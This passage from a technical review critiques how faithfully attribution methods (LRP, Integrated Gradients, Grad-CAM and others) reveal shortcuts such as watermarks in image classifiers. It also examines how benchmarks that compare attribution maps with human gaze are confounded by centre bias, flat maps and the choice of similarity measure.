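| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 |
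| Laplace filter | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Photograph itself | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

On the unmarked copies, every average was between 0.97 and 1.25. The watermark therefore raised the score for every method and every kind of training, and for both controls. After balanced training, four of the five methods gave the watermark almost exactly as much importance as the Laplace filter did, although equal averages don't mean the maps were the same.

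The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in RIW each factor explained. The presence of a watermark explained between 45% (Deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε), compared with 39% for the Laplace filter and 51% for the photograph itself. The difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2% to 3%. Experiments with the watermark in random positions gave similar results.

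Clark and colleagues concluded that low-level properties of the test image dominate these maps, "largely independent of the actual model". They did not rule out smaller contributions from informativeness and novelty.

### The comparison between networks

The effect of the watermark's presence is weak evidence for this conclusion, because even a perfect method would show a large effect on networks that use the watermark. A faithful map of such a network should mark the watermark only when it is there. A better test compares different networks on the same watermarked images.

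The published 2% to 3% comes from an analysis that pooled watermarked and unmarked images, so it is not quite that comparison. Pooling lowers the share of variation explained by training, because training could hardly affect the RIW in images without a watermark, and the large gap between the two kinds of image added to the total variation.

Among watermarked images alone, the difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 9% of the variation for Deconvolution, 10% to 15% for Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and 19% for LRP-αβ. These are rough estimates calculated from the paper's means and standard errors. The same calculation reproduces the published figures when it includes the unmarked images.

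These effects are moderate, but they would not help a developer much. If someone drew one watermarked map at random from each kind of network, the map from the network with the shortcut would have the higher RIW about 67% of the time for Deconvolution and 75% for LRP-αβ, assuming the scores are roughly normally distributed. The figures for single networks are probably lower, because the published scores are averages over five networks. A developer also usually has only one network, with no counterpart to compare it with. An RIW of 1.85 from Integrated Gradients is typical of a network with the shortcut, but a network without it could easily produce the same value.

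The networks trained without watermarks are a bigger problem for the claim that the maps are largely independent of the model. Their maps assigned the watermark the most importance under every method. By the same rough estimate, on watermarked images alone, the difference between balanced training and training without watermarks explains 47% of the variation for LRP-ε and 67% for Deconvolution. The photographs are identical, so this variation must come from the networks. The maps depended strongly on the model, but not mainly on whether the watermark had been informative.

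The watermark's extra importance may even have been partly correct. The networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8 on clean images, 87.1 when half of each class had a watermark, and 84.7 when most watermarks were on dogs. If the watermark had only made the animals harder to see, the last two scores should have been about the same. The drop from 87.1 to 84.7 suggests that the unfamiliar watermark pushed these networks towards "cat", at least on average, in which case a faithful map would have to mark it.

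The balanced networks are a better example of misleading maps, because their AUROC barely differed between the three test sets, yet most methods gave the watermark about 1.7 times the average importance. But suppression could also produce a stable AUROC, if the networks used the watermark to clean up the rest of the image. The researchers could have distinguished the two cases by measuring how much each network's output changed when they added the watermark to a photograph. They had the paired images for this test, but the paper doesn't report it.

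### Reversing the colour code

The watermark was brighter than its surroundings and full of sharp edges, so either property could have raised the scores. To separate them, Clark and colleagues trained new networks on the same photographs with each pixel value x replaced by 1 − x, so that white became 0 and black became 1. This reverses the sign of the Laplace filter's output but leaves its size unchanged. A method that responds to edges should still mark the watermark, while one that responds to large pixel values should mark it less.

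The new networks were about as accurate as the old ones and depended on the watermark in the same way. Those with confounded training fell from 92.2 to 78.2 when the watermark stopped being informative. The attribution methods, however, no longer agreed:

- Deconvolution still gave the area a higher RIW when the watermark was present. So did LRP-αβ, although the paper contradicts itself about whether this held after balanced training.
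- Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave the area a lower RIW when the watermark was present, whatever the training.
- Integrated Gradients also gave it a lower RIW after confounded and balanced training, and showed no clear change for networks trained without watermarks.

This reversal is the strongest evidence in the paper against Gradient SHAP, LRP-ε and Integrated Gradients. The AUROC shows that the confounded networks used the watermark, yet adding it to a photograph made the watermarked area look less important in these methods' maps. A developer using this colour code to look for a shortcut might have missed the watermark.

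Multiplication by the input, which favours pixels with large values, probably explains this. The new code also changed the zero baseline from black to white, so a light watermark was now close to the baseline and Integrated Gradients had less difference to attribute. One could defend the method as correctly measuring something different, but few people looking at the finished map would know that a technical detail like the colour code had changed what was measured.

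The experiment also shows that "salience" is a misleading name for the cause. The colour code changes the numbers that store a photograph but not how it looks, so a viewer would have found the watermark equally conspicuous in both versions. Its perceptual salience therefore can't explain why these three methods' scores reversed. Clark and colleagues infer that raw intensity matters more than edges for most of the methods. For Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, edges are the more plausible cause.

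### A shortcut that covers the whole image

The second study used brightness as the shortcut. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and stored each as three channels: hue, lightness and saturation. For the confounded training set, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. For the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the baseline set, every photograph had the same distribution of lightness.

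The confounded networks learned the shortcut even more thoroughly than the networks in the watermark study did. Their AUROC was 96.8 on confounded images and 64.3 on balanced ones.

The researchers then measured how much importance each map gave to the lightness channel, relative to the average of the three channels. For these networks, darkness was as good a clue to "animal" as brightness was to "vehicle". A method that tracks informativeness should therefore have given the lightness channel more importance in both dark and bright images than in ordinary ones. Instead, four of the five methods gave it more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, after every kind of training. Multiplication by the input would again produce this pattern.

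Deconvolution was the exception. It gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and bright images after confounded training, but showed no noticeable difference after balanced or baseline training. This is the pattern expected if importance depends on informativeness. The effect was small, but it shows that the other methods' result was not inevitable.

### How far the result reaches

The five methods provide less independent evidence than five unrelated methods would. Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε are all closely related to gradient × input, so their similar behavior is unsurprising. Clark and colleagues did not test the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, LIME or occlusion. Occlusion was the only method that had consistently beaten an edge detector at finding planted patches.

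They also took the absolute value of every score, which discarded the direction of the evidence. That direction might have distinguished the networks better, since the watermark should count in favour of "dog" after confounded training but favour neither animal consistently after balanced training. Comparing signed scores could have tested this.

The researchers trained small networks, all with three convolutional layers, from scratch. They kept the methods' default settings because people who use these tools usually have no correct answers to tune them against. That is reasonable for judging how the tools work in practice, but a different baseline or LRP rule might have done better. The statistical analysis used only one of the five data splits, so the tiny p-values show that the differences hold across photographs, not that they would recur with new training data.

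Some of Lapuschkin and colleagues' other results are hard to attribute to salience. They grouped the neural network's LRP maps by similarity and found a cluster of aeroplane pictures in which the relevance lay on the padding, the strips that software adds to make a picture square. The padding was mostly plain blue, with no edges to attract an edge filter. When they changed it, the network's output changed strongly, confirming that the maps had revealed an inconspicuous shortcut.

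Clark and colleagues suggest that salience could also explain the maps of networks that play Atari games, where the important objects stand out against plain backgrounds. But Lapuschkin and colleagues gave the same 1,000 frames of the game Breakout to 200 snapshots of a network in training, and calculated a ratio like the RIW for each object. The ball gained relevance first and the paddle soon after. The tunnel that a skilled player digs through the bricks gained relevance from about the fortieth snapshot. The objects' contrast was the same for every snapshot, so it can't explain this order. Gradient maps of the same frames never responded to the tunnel.

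### Related tests by other groups

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Clark and colleagues or a direct replication, but several earlier studies compared networks in a similar way. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs into photographs of scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then computed attribution maps for both networks on the same pictures. Of the methods they tested, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two networks in the score it gave the object. They also trained scene classifiers for which the dog was a more or less useful clue. Grad-CAM's maps closely tracked the dog's usefulness, while the other methods' maps changed much less and Guided Backpropagation's hardly changed. This is a good reason not to extend Clark and colleagues' conclusion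 to Grad-CAM.

Yang and Kim also ran the kind of check that the watermark study lacks. They adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed a scene classifier's output, though the dog was still plainly visible. Apart from Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, most methods scored the region much higher with the dog than without it in over 80% of pictures. Some of these cases may not be errors, because parts of the dog could push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, and the maps kept only positive scores.

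*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) sorted networks by adding a hospital tag to images from other classes and measuring how often each network switched to the tag's class. Networks that switched more than 85% of the time counted as relying on the tag, and those that switched less than 10% of the time counted as normal. The researchers then used SSIM to compare each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. For gradient maps of hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.65 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.56 for normal ones. For photographs of dogs, the normal networks scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71.

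However, SSIM is a poor measure for this purpose. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) found that artificial heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 out of 1 for similarity to the ideal map. They instead trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without, then used maps from 70 of each to train a classifier to identify which kind of network a map came from. On maps from the remaining 60 networks, the classifier was right 87% to 96% of the time for images that contained a planted square or stripe.

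Cardozo and colleagues conclude that the maps contain much information about shortcuts, but often in a form that people can't see. But their networks without the shortcut were trained on clean images, and Clark and colleagues found that such networks react strongly to an unfamiliar mark. The second classifier may therefore have separated networks by whether their training images included the square or stripe, rather than by whether they relied on it. Repeating the test with networks trained on balanced data would settle this.

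## How well attribution maps match recorded gaze, and how well position alone does

Researchers can measure the plausibility of an attribution map by comparing it with a gaze map of the same picture. The result means little unless we know how well a map that doesn't depend on the model matches that gaze.

### Three kinds of network compared with gaze

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared three image classifiers with human gaze. They were ResNet-50, a convolutional network; ViT-Base, a vision transformer; and Vision Mamba, which processes image patches as a sequence and updates an internal state as it goes. The researchers took versions trained on ImageNet and trained them further on 200 bird species, three kinds of chest X-ray (normal, pneumonia and heart failure) and seven facial expressions. They did not use gaze in training.

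The gaze data came from different people doing different tasks. Twenty-five people with no special knowledge of birds compared two similar species, then had three seconds to classify a single photograph. One radiologist read all 1,083 X-rays. Twenty students and university staff looked freely at 120 photographs of faces.

For ResNet-50, the researchers used Grad-CAM and two variants that weight the feature maps differently. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and uses the resulting class score as the weight. Ablation-CAM sets each feature map to zero and measures how far the class score falls. For the other two networks, they used versions of LRP. Because each architecture had its own attribution method, a difference between ResNet-50 and the transformer could come from the architecture or the method.

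Before comparing two maps, Stefani and colleagues set negative scores to zero and rescaled each map so that its scores added up to 1. If P is the attribution map and Q is the gaze map, their three measures are:

Jensen–Shannon similarity = 1 − ½ Σ [P log₂(P/M) + Q log₂(Q/M)], where M = (P + Q)/2

Chi-square similarity = 1 − Σ (P − Q)² / (P + Q)

Pearson correlation = Σ (P − m)(Q − m) / √[Σ (P − m)² × Σ (Q − m)²]

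The sums run over all pixels, and m is the average score, which is the same for both maps. For the first measure, suppose we toss a coin to choose one of the two maps, then draw a pixel at random in proportion to that map's scores. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the information, in bits, that the pixel gives us about which map it came from. Subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The chi-square similarity adds up the differences pixel by pixel and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation measures how consistently the two maps rise above and fall below their average in the same places.

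These are the average results on test images. "Frozen" means that the researchers did not change the transformer's backbone, all its layers before the final classifier, after ImageNet training.

| Images | Network and method | Accuracy | Jensen–Shannon | Chi-square | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 84.5% | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Birds | ViT, LRP | 87.6% | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
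| Birds | ViT frozen, LRP | 83.7% | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Birds | Vision Mamba, LRP | 84.3% | 0.34 | −0.36 | 0.13 |
| X-rays | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 78.5% | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| X-rays | ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 78.5% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| X-rays | ViT, LRP | 81.3% | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| X-rays | ViT frozen, LRP | 73.8% | 0.65 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| X-rays | Vision Mamba, LRP | 63.6% | 0.82 | 0.87 | −0.01 |
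| Faces | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 96.3% | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Faces | ViT, LRP | 97.9% | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Faces | ViT frozen, LRP | 70.2% | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Faces | Vision Mamba, LRP | 97.2% | 0.36 | −0.28 | −0.11 |

Vision Mamba was the least accurate classifier on the X-rays, yet its maps had the highest Jensen–Shannon and chi-square similarity to the radiologist's gaze. Their correlation with it was about zero. Stefani and colleagues conclude that such a map is "correct in where it looks and uninformative in how strongly it looks there".

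Freezing the transformer's backbone had a similar effect on X-rays. The Jensen–Shannon similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but accuracy fell by more than seven percentage points and the correlation fell from 0.16 to −0.04. The paper calls this an improvement in interpretability. On birds and faces, freezing lowered all three measures, so the claim depends on two measures on one dataset.

### What a nearly flat map can score

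A map does not need to find the right region to get scores like these. Suppose we divide an X-ray into quarters and add up the scores in each:

```
               gaze    map
upper left     0.30    0.25
upper right    0.25    0.26
lower left     0.25    0.24
lower right    0.20    0.25
```

The map is almost flat, and its brightest quarter is not the one where the radiologist looked most. Its Jensen–Shannon similarity to the gaze is still about 0.996 and its chi-square similarity is 0.99, but its correlation with the gaze is exactly 0. If we subtract the average of 0.25, the gaze becomes (0.05, 0, 0, −0.05) and the map becomes (0, 0.01, −0.01, 0), so wherever one differs from its average, the other does not. The first two measures don't subtract the average, so the map scores high on them for putting roughly a quarter of its score in each quarter, as any flat map would.

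A flat map scores higher when people's gaze is more spread out. If the gaze were (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10), a flat map would get a Jensen–Shannon similarity of 0.85 and a chi-square similarity of 0.59. A radiologist checking both lungs and the heart probably looks at much of the image, which would favour flat maps, while someone looking for the marking that distinguishes two birds looks at a smaller area. This could explain why Vision Mamba had the highest Jensen–Shannon score on X-rays and the lowest on birds and faces.

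The scores alone can't establish that the Mamba maps were nearly flat, and Stefani and colleagues call the maps highly localized. A map that covers the right region could also have a correlation near zero if it contains a few extremely bright pixels. To tell these cases apart, the researchers could score a flat map against the same gaze data. If it also reached about 0.82, Vision Mamba's score would be no evidence that its maps pick out where people looked. The score is also unstable. It was 0.74 on the 976 training images and 0.82 on the 107 test images, and the researchers suspect a numerical problem in the attribution rule.

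The Jensen–Shannon scores also don't match the paper's formula. By that formula, the Jensen–Shannon similarity of two maps can never be lower than (1 + chi-square similarity)/2. A chi-square similarity of 0.87 would therefore require a Jensen–Shannon similarity of at least 0.93, but the table has 0.82. The published scores instead fit 1 minus the square root of the divergence in natural logarithms, which is what a popular Python library returns by default. Calculated that way, the nearly flat map above would score 0.95 instead of 0.996. The difference hardly affects which method scores higher, but it changes the scale, so readers can't compare these scores with ones calculated as the paper describes.

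### A high correlation without a shared reason

The correlation of 0.74 on birds is more impressive, since a flat map could not achieve it. But a map can correlate well with gaze just by highlighting the bird. Suppose the gaze map is a round patch centred on the bird's head, with a width σ of a tenth of the picture. An equally wide patch centred on the wing, a tenth of the picture away, would correlate with it at about 0.75. A correlation of 0.74 is therefore not enough to tell whether the network relied on the part of the bird that people looked at.

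In the face images, Stefani and colleagues observed that people looked mostly at the nose and eyes, while the ResNet-50 maps were brightest around the mouth and cheeks. They infer that the network relies on the shape of the mouth. If so, the people and the network used different parts of the face, yet the maps still correlated with gaze at 0.68. In a portrait, maps that highlight different parts of the face will still match fairly well because the rest of the picture is background.

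The maps of different networks matched each other about as well as they matched gaze. The correlation between the ResNet-50 and transformer maps was 0.74 on birds and 0.70 on faces. It dropped to 0.22 on X-rays, which have no single object against a background. We would expect this pattern if the high correlations came mostly from locating the object.

The study's results tables include no map made without a model, so we can't tell how much of any score required a network. Scoring a central blob would show how much came from the subject's position, and scoring a filled outline of the bird would show how much came from locating it. For X-rays, the strictest control would be the average of the radiologist's gaze maps for other patients. Chest X-rays all have nearly the same layout, so this average would probably match a new gaze map well, even though it would be the same for a healthy patient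 and one with pneumonia. Scoring maps from a copy of each network with random weights would show whether training affected the match.

Stefani and colleagues say they aim only to measure how closely a network resembles people, not to show that the resemblance makes it better. That is a reasonable aim, but the measurement still needs a control, because without one readers cannot tell whether 0.74 is high.

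### Centre bias

The central blob is a strong control because of centre bias. Photographed subjects tend to lie near the middle of the frame, and people look there whatever the picture contains, so the blob can predict gaze quite well without using any information about the image.

*Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) measured how well six programs predict where people look in an image. Sirotkina showed news photographs to 2,993 American adults at home, for five seconds each, and estimated their gaze through their webcams. Four of the programs were deep networks trained on records of human attention, and two were older detectors that calculate a map from image statistics, without any human data. None of the six explains a classifier, so we treat all their maps as model-independent.

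The score is the chance that a map gives a higher value to a place where someone looked than to a comparison place, so guessing gives 0.5. For the raw score, the comparison places come from anywhere in the picture. For the centre-corrected score, they are places where people looked in other pictures. Those places also cluster in the middle, so a map gains nothing by favouring the middle.

| Map | News photographs, raw | News photographs, centre-corrected | Laboratory photographs, raw |
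|---|---|---|---|
| Central blob | 0.715 | 0.502 | 0.828 |
| Deep networks | 0.681 to 0.692 | 0.534 to 0.543 | 0.878 to 0.905 |
| Older detectors | 0.549 to 0.563 | 0.513 to 0.522 | 0.643 to 0.678 |
| Gaze of other viewers | 0.735 | 0.547 | 0.912 |

On news photographs, the central blob beat all six programs on the raw score, getting about 91% of the way from chance to the score of a map made from other people's gaze. On the laboratory photographs, the deep networks beat the blob, but it still got 80% of the way.

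Webcams measure gaze with a typical error of 3.7 degrees, compared with 0.8 in the laboratory. This error could blur the results and so favour a blob. Sirotkina therefore repeated the comparison using only the tenth of viewers with the most precise webcam recordings, and the blob still performed best.

She also examined what the programs' maps depended on. For each program she fitted a regression that predicted its map from four properties of each place: closeness to the centre, local contrast, whether a person was there, and the size of the object there. The coefficients are in standard deviations:

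| Program | Closeness to centre | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Deep networks | 0.43 to 0.55 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Older detectors | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.39 to 0.54 |

Sirotkina concludes that distance from the centre drives the deep networks and that contrast drives the older detectors. This holds among the four properties compared, but together they explained only 21% to 38% of the variation in the deep networks' maps. Most of the variation comes from something else, which must be useful because these networks beat the blob on the centre-corrected score.

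The older detectors respond to contrast, as edge filters do, and predicted gaze poorly, while the blob predicted it well. An edge filter is therefore an easy baseline for an attribution method to beat at matching gaze, and the blob is a harder one.

### Controls that use only position

Tests of whether a map locates an object have the same weakness. In the pointing game, a common test, the researcher takes the brightest point of a map and counts a hit if that point lies inside the labelled object. A rule that always picks the middle of the picture needs no network and scores a hit whenever the object covers the middle. Researchers should compare an attribution method's success rate with that rule's on the same pictures, because the rule will do well on portraits and badly on street scenes.

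Diseases also tend to appear in particular places in medical images. Researchers can average the outlines that radiologists drew around the disease in earlier scans and use the result as the map for every new scan. This average mask contains medical knowledge about the disease's usual location, but no information about the individual patient or the classifier. If an attribution method locates disease no better than this mask, its maps may still be faithful to the classifier, but their accuracy at locating disease is not evidence that they are.

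*There is More to Attention* did use a central blob, a 7 × 7 grid with a 1 in the middle and zeros elsewhere, enlarged to the size of the picture. It tested how the network was affected by deleting the highest-scoring parts of a picture first, compared with deleting the lowest-scoring parts first. A larger difference was better. On ImageNet photographs, random scores got 0.02 and the blob got 1.26. Six of the seven attribution methods scored between 7.1 and 8.7, far more than position alone could explain. The seventh got 1.31, and it did worse than the blob on the two other sets of images.

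The study left the blob out of its comparison with human attention, where position probably matters more. Its best method correlated with human maps at 0.49 on photographs of buildings in Mexico and at 0.68 on SALICON, a set of everyday scenes where people pointed with a mouse. Without the blob's correlation, we can't tell whether the method scored higher on SALICON because its explanations were better or because the pictures had a stronger centre bias.

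### Which methods look most human

*Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) is one of the broadest comparisons between attribution maps and human responses. It used only 25 pictures but measured responses to each in six ways. Three were gaze maps, recorded while people looked freely, searched for an object, or searched for whatever stood out. For the fourth, people rated how recognisable small circular patches of the picture were. For the fifth, they saw a dot on the picture twice and judged whether it had moved. For the sixth, one person marked where they remembered seeing a dot, and the next person saw the dot at the marked position and did the same. After 20 rounds, the dots had drifted towards the places where people tended to misremember them.

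Gaze maps from different tasks correlated with each other at 0.72 to 0.86, but with the memory maps at only 0.14 to 0.17. Because the six measures did not all agree closely, the researchers also combined them into one measure that captured as much of their shared variation as possible, about 53% of the total.

They compared this shared map with attribution maps from ten ordinary classifiers, using six methods, and with the maps of four networks that have attention modules, which are trained layers that weight the regions of an image. These were the average correlations:

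| Maps | Correlation with the shared human map |
|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation and its variants | 0.51 |
| Built-in attention modules | 0.38 |
| Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and CAMERAS | 0.27 |

The highest correlation was 0.71, for Guided Backpropagation with SmoothGrad on AlexNet, one of the oldest and simplest networks in the study. But ResNets had the most human-like maps overall, with an average correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.25 to 0.42 for the other architectures. Across the individual measures, the kind of attribution method explained 36% of the variation in how well the maps matched people, the architecture explained 25%, and the training data 1.5%.

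The choice of attribution method, which is not part of the classifier, mattered more than the classifier's architecture or training data. Guided Backpropagation, the most human-like method in Langlois and colleagues' results, responds little to a network's last layers. In Yang and Kim's experiments, it also tracked an object's usefulness to a classifier much less closely than Grad-CAM did. A developer who picked the most human-like method would therefore pick one that reveals less than others about what a network had learned.

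Blurring may have contributed to the result. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers blurred each method's maps by whatever amount best matched the human maps. To check for overfitting, they chose the blur on half of the pictures and tested it on the rest. The best method scored 0.71 on both halves, so the chosen blur carries over to new pictures. But blurring also turns a thin outline into a soft patch over the object, and it would do the same to an edge map. Without a comparison to a blurred edge map, we don't know how much of the 0.71 comes from the network.

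Langlois and colleagues also included two other model-independent maps, which provide the best evidence on the question. Graph-Based Visual Saliency combines maps of contrast, brightness and line direction, then picks out places that differ from their surroundings. Boolean Map based Saliency finds regions enclosed by a boundary. The researchers report that attribution maps predicted the human measures "just as well as" these programs, and they present this as a success. For someone who wants to explain a classifier, the result is a warning, because a program that never used the classifier could have produced an equally human-like map.

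Two further experiments tested whether the highlighted regions matter. In the first, 3,600 participants saw masked pictures for a fifth of a second and chose a description. They did better when the mask came from the attribution map of the same picture than when it came from another picture, and the difference was larger with Guided Backpropagation than with Grad-CAM. This shows that people find the highlighted regions informative, but it doesn't show what the network used.

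The second experiment is more relevant to networks. The researchers masked pictures with the human maps and found that classifiers' answers changed less when the mask came from the same picture than when it came from a different one. The regions that people select therefore contain information that the networks can use. But a mask from a different picture would often have hidden the object, and a mask made from an edge map or a gaze predictor might have preserved the classifiers' answers just as well as the human maps did.

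### How the task and the picture change the match

Langlois and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and related methods matched people worst, but in the Padova study Grad-CAM had some of the highest correlations. Differences between the pictures may be one reason, since Grad-CAM highlights a soft patch, which suits a photograph of a single bird better than a street with cars and houses.

Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, varied both the pictures and the task. They used 60 photographs: 20 of a lighthouse or windmill, 20 of an office or dining room, and 20 of a desert or wheat field. Twenty-five people classified every photograph three times. The first time, an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The second time, they deliberately looked at the areas that mattered most for their decision. The third time, they outlined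 the relevant area with a mouse. The researchers compared the results with Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet-152 trained to classify scenes.

They measured the match by overlap and by Pearson correlation. For the overlap, they kept only the highest-scoring 5% of each map and calculated what share of the two areas coincided. Two areas placed at random would overlap by 0.05 on average. They calculated the correlation on the full maps.

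| Human map compared with Grad-CAM | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap: ordinary gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Overlap: deliberate gaze | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Overlap: drawing | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Correlation: ordinary gaze | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Correlation: deliberate gaze | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Correlation: drawing | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Grad-CAM matched people far better on objects than on landscapes when the match was measured by overlap, but the kind of picture made no significant difference when it was measured by correlation. The two measures differed most for the drawings of landscapes, where the same pairs of maps overlapped at about chance level but correlated at 0.55. A likely reason is that people drew around large stretches of sand or wheat. Grad-CAM's map may cover much of the same stretch, but the top 5% of such a broad drawing is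 nearly arbitrary. Someone who reported only one measure could conclude that the network and the people agreed, or that they didn't, depending on the measure.

The task also affected the match. Grad-CAM's correlation with drawings was almost twice its correlation with gaze, even though the network, pictures and Grad-CAM maps were the same. People also look at things irrelevant to the decision. Müller and colleagues noticed that people looked at boats near a lighthouse and at anyone sitting in an office, and they conclude that the low overlap for object pictures was often due to gaze rather than Grad-CAM. On landscapes, people's gaze drifted to the middle even when nothing informative was there, while the Grad-CAM maps showed no sign of centre bias. The researchers based these observations on looking at the maps and did not test them statistically.

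Centre bias can raise or lower an attribution map's score against recorded gaze. When the subject is in the middle, as in most bird photographs and portraits, it makes gaze and attribution maps agree for a reason unrelated to the network's decision. It lowers the score of a faithful map when the network relies on something near the edge of the frame.

The result also depends on whose gaze the researchers record. Sirotkina found that groups of viewers look at largely the same places but for different lengths of time. In scenes containing text, young adults in a museum spent 21.6% of their fixation time on the text, while children aged three to six, most of whom can't read yet, spent 6.4%. Stefani and colleagues' gaze maps, like many others, give longer fixations more weight. If a classifier relied on a shop sign to recognise a street, the same faithful attribution map would therefore match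 the adults' gaze map better than the children's.

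## Human attention maps used as a yardstick and as an explanation

Some researchers treat human attention as the standard for attribution maps and rank methods by how closely their maps match it. Others have tested gaze maps for faithfulness, as if the maps were explanations of a network. The people whose gaze was recorded knew nothing about how the network works, so if a gaze map scores well, the tests may not measure faithfulness.

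### A gaze benchmark and its imitator

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, built the Human Saliency Benchmark from 160 photographs in 20 classes. In a pilot study, 20 people first looked freely at each photograph for five seconds. In a second session, they saw the photographs again with their labels and typed why each label fitted. While explaining, they focused on fewer features and looked less often at things unrelated to the object. Free-viewing gaze is therefore a doubtful standard for explanations.

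Another 42 people did the explanation task, making 62 in all. Two data scientists rated the written explanations, and people who explored more of the object's features tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.48). The benchmark uses only the gaze of the 47 people with this exploratory pattern, so it represents good explainers more than viewers in general.

Recording gaze for every new picture is expensive, so the researchers trained a network, the Human Saliency Imitator, to predict it. The imitator builds on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with descriptions using 400 million pairs. It divides a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, calculates how well each cell matches a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra", and combines these scores with other image features to produce a map. On photographs held out from training, its maps correlated with recorded gaze at 0.882. A version that never received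 the label reached 0.875, so the prediction depended almost entirely on the photograph.

Yang and colleagues used the imitator to rank three attribution methods for a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet photographs. One was RISE, which hides random parts of an image many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class score high. The measure was the average error between each method's map and the imitator's:

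| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.89 |

The imitator receives the photograph and its label but has no access to the ResNet-50. If that classifier recognised zebras by the grass, a method that revealed this would score lower for doing so.

Maps made of thin lines also score badly on this kind of measure. Suppose the reference map is an even patch, we scale both maps to sum to 1, and the error is the share that doesn't overlap. A map that marks only a tenth of the patch's pixels, all correctly, then has an error of 0.9. That would put Guided Backpropagation, which mostly draws edges, at a disadvantage. When Langlois and colleagues blurred every method's maps before comparing them with human responses, Guided Backpropagation scored well above Grad-CAM. The two methods therefore ranked in opposite orders on the two human standards.

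### Masks drawn by hand

Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, asked ten people to outline the part of each of 100 photographs that mattered most for recognising the object. They compared the outlined regions with LIME maps of the classifier Inception v3. LIME's precision, the share of its highlighted area that fell inside the outlined regions, was 0.39. Its recall, the share of the outlined regions that it covered, was 0.58. Mohseni and Ragan took the low precision as a sign that LIME had highlighted irrelevant regions. But Inception may have been using the background, in which case LIME's highlighting of it was correct.

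*Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) is a larger version that covers 1,100 photographs, each marked by ten online workers. The researchers trimmed every mask to the exact outline of the object to remove marking errors, so no background pixel can count as a correct part of an explanation. Most of the photographs come from PASCAL VOC, whose 2007 edition contained the horses with the copyright tag. A map that exposed a classifier's reliance on that tag would score badly against these masks.

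To check the benchmark, Mohseni and colleagues recruited 200 people to rate Grad-CAM maps of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated with the maps' benchmark scores at 0.428, compared with 0.268 for scores based on plain outlines of the animals. The benchmark's masks therefore predict what people consider a good explanation better than the outlines do, but they account for only about 18% of the variation in ratings. People also judged maps more harshly for missing part of the animal than for spilling onto the background. This bias is a problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, which often appear as highlights on the background.

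### A method with gaze-like maps by design

*Human-inspired Explanations for Vision Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Panda, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2024) introduced FovEx, a method that imitates how people see sharply only where they look. It starts with a blurred photograph and sharpens one spot, then uses the classifier's gradient to move to a spot that should make the correct class more likely, and repeats. The final map is a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps, one for each spot. Researchers construct gaze maps in much the same way, so some of the resemblance between FovEx maps and gaze maps comes from how both are made.

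FovEx matched gaze better than the other attribution methods on photographs that people had viewed freely. Its average score where people looked was 0.72 standard deviations above the map's mean, about three times the figure for Grad-CAM. Panda and colleagues describe this alignment as "enhancing our confidence" that FovEx can close the interpretation gap between humans and machines.

Agreement with human gaze is weak support for trusting an explanation. On another measure of gaze agreement, where guessing gives 0.5, FovEx scored 0.704. A central blob scored 0.828 on Sirotkina's laboratory photographs, although the comparison is rough because the scores come from separate studies. On the transformer ViT-B/16, FovEx also did worse on the deletion test than every other method except a random control, but it did best on the reverse test, which adds pixels instead of removing them.

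### What a human standard can settle

The best defence of these benchmarks is that people have to read the maps. A faithful map is little use if nobody can understand it, and maps that seem senseless can make people distrust an accurate classifier. Human-drawn masks can also be reused, whereas a rating study must be repeated for every new method. If two methods are equally faithful, it is reasonable to prefer the one with maps that people find easier to understand.

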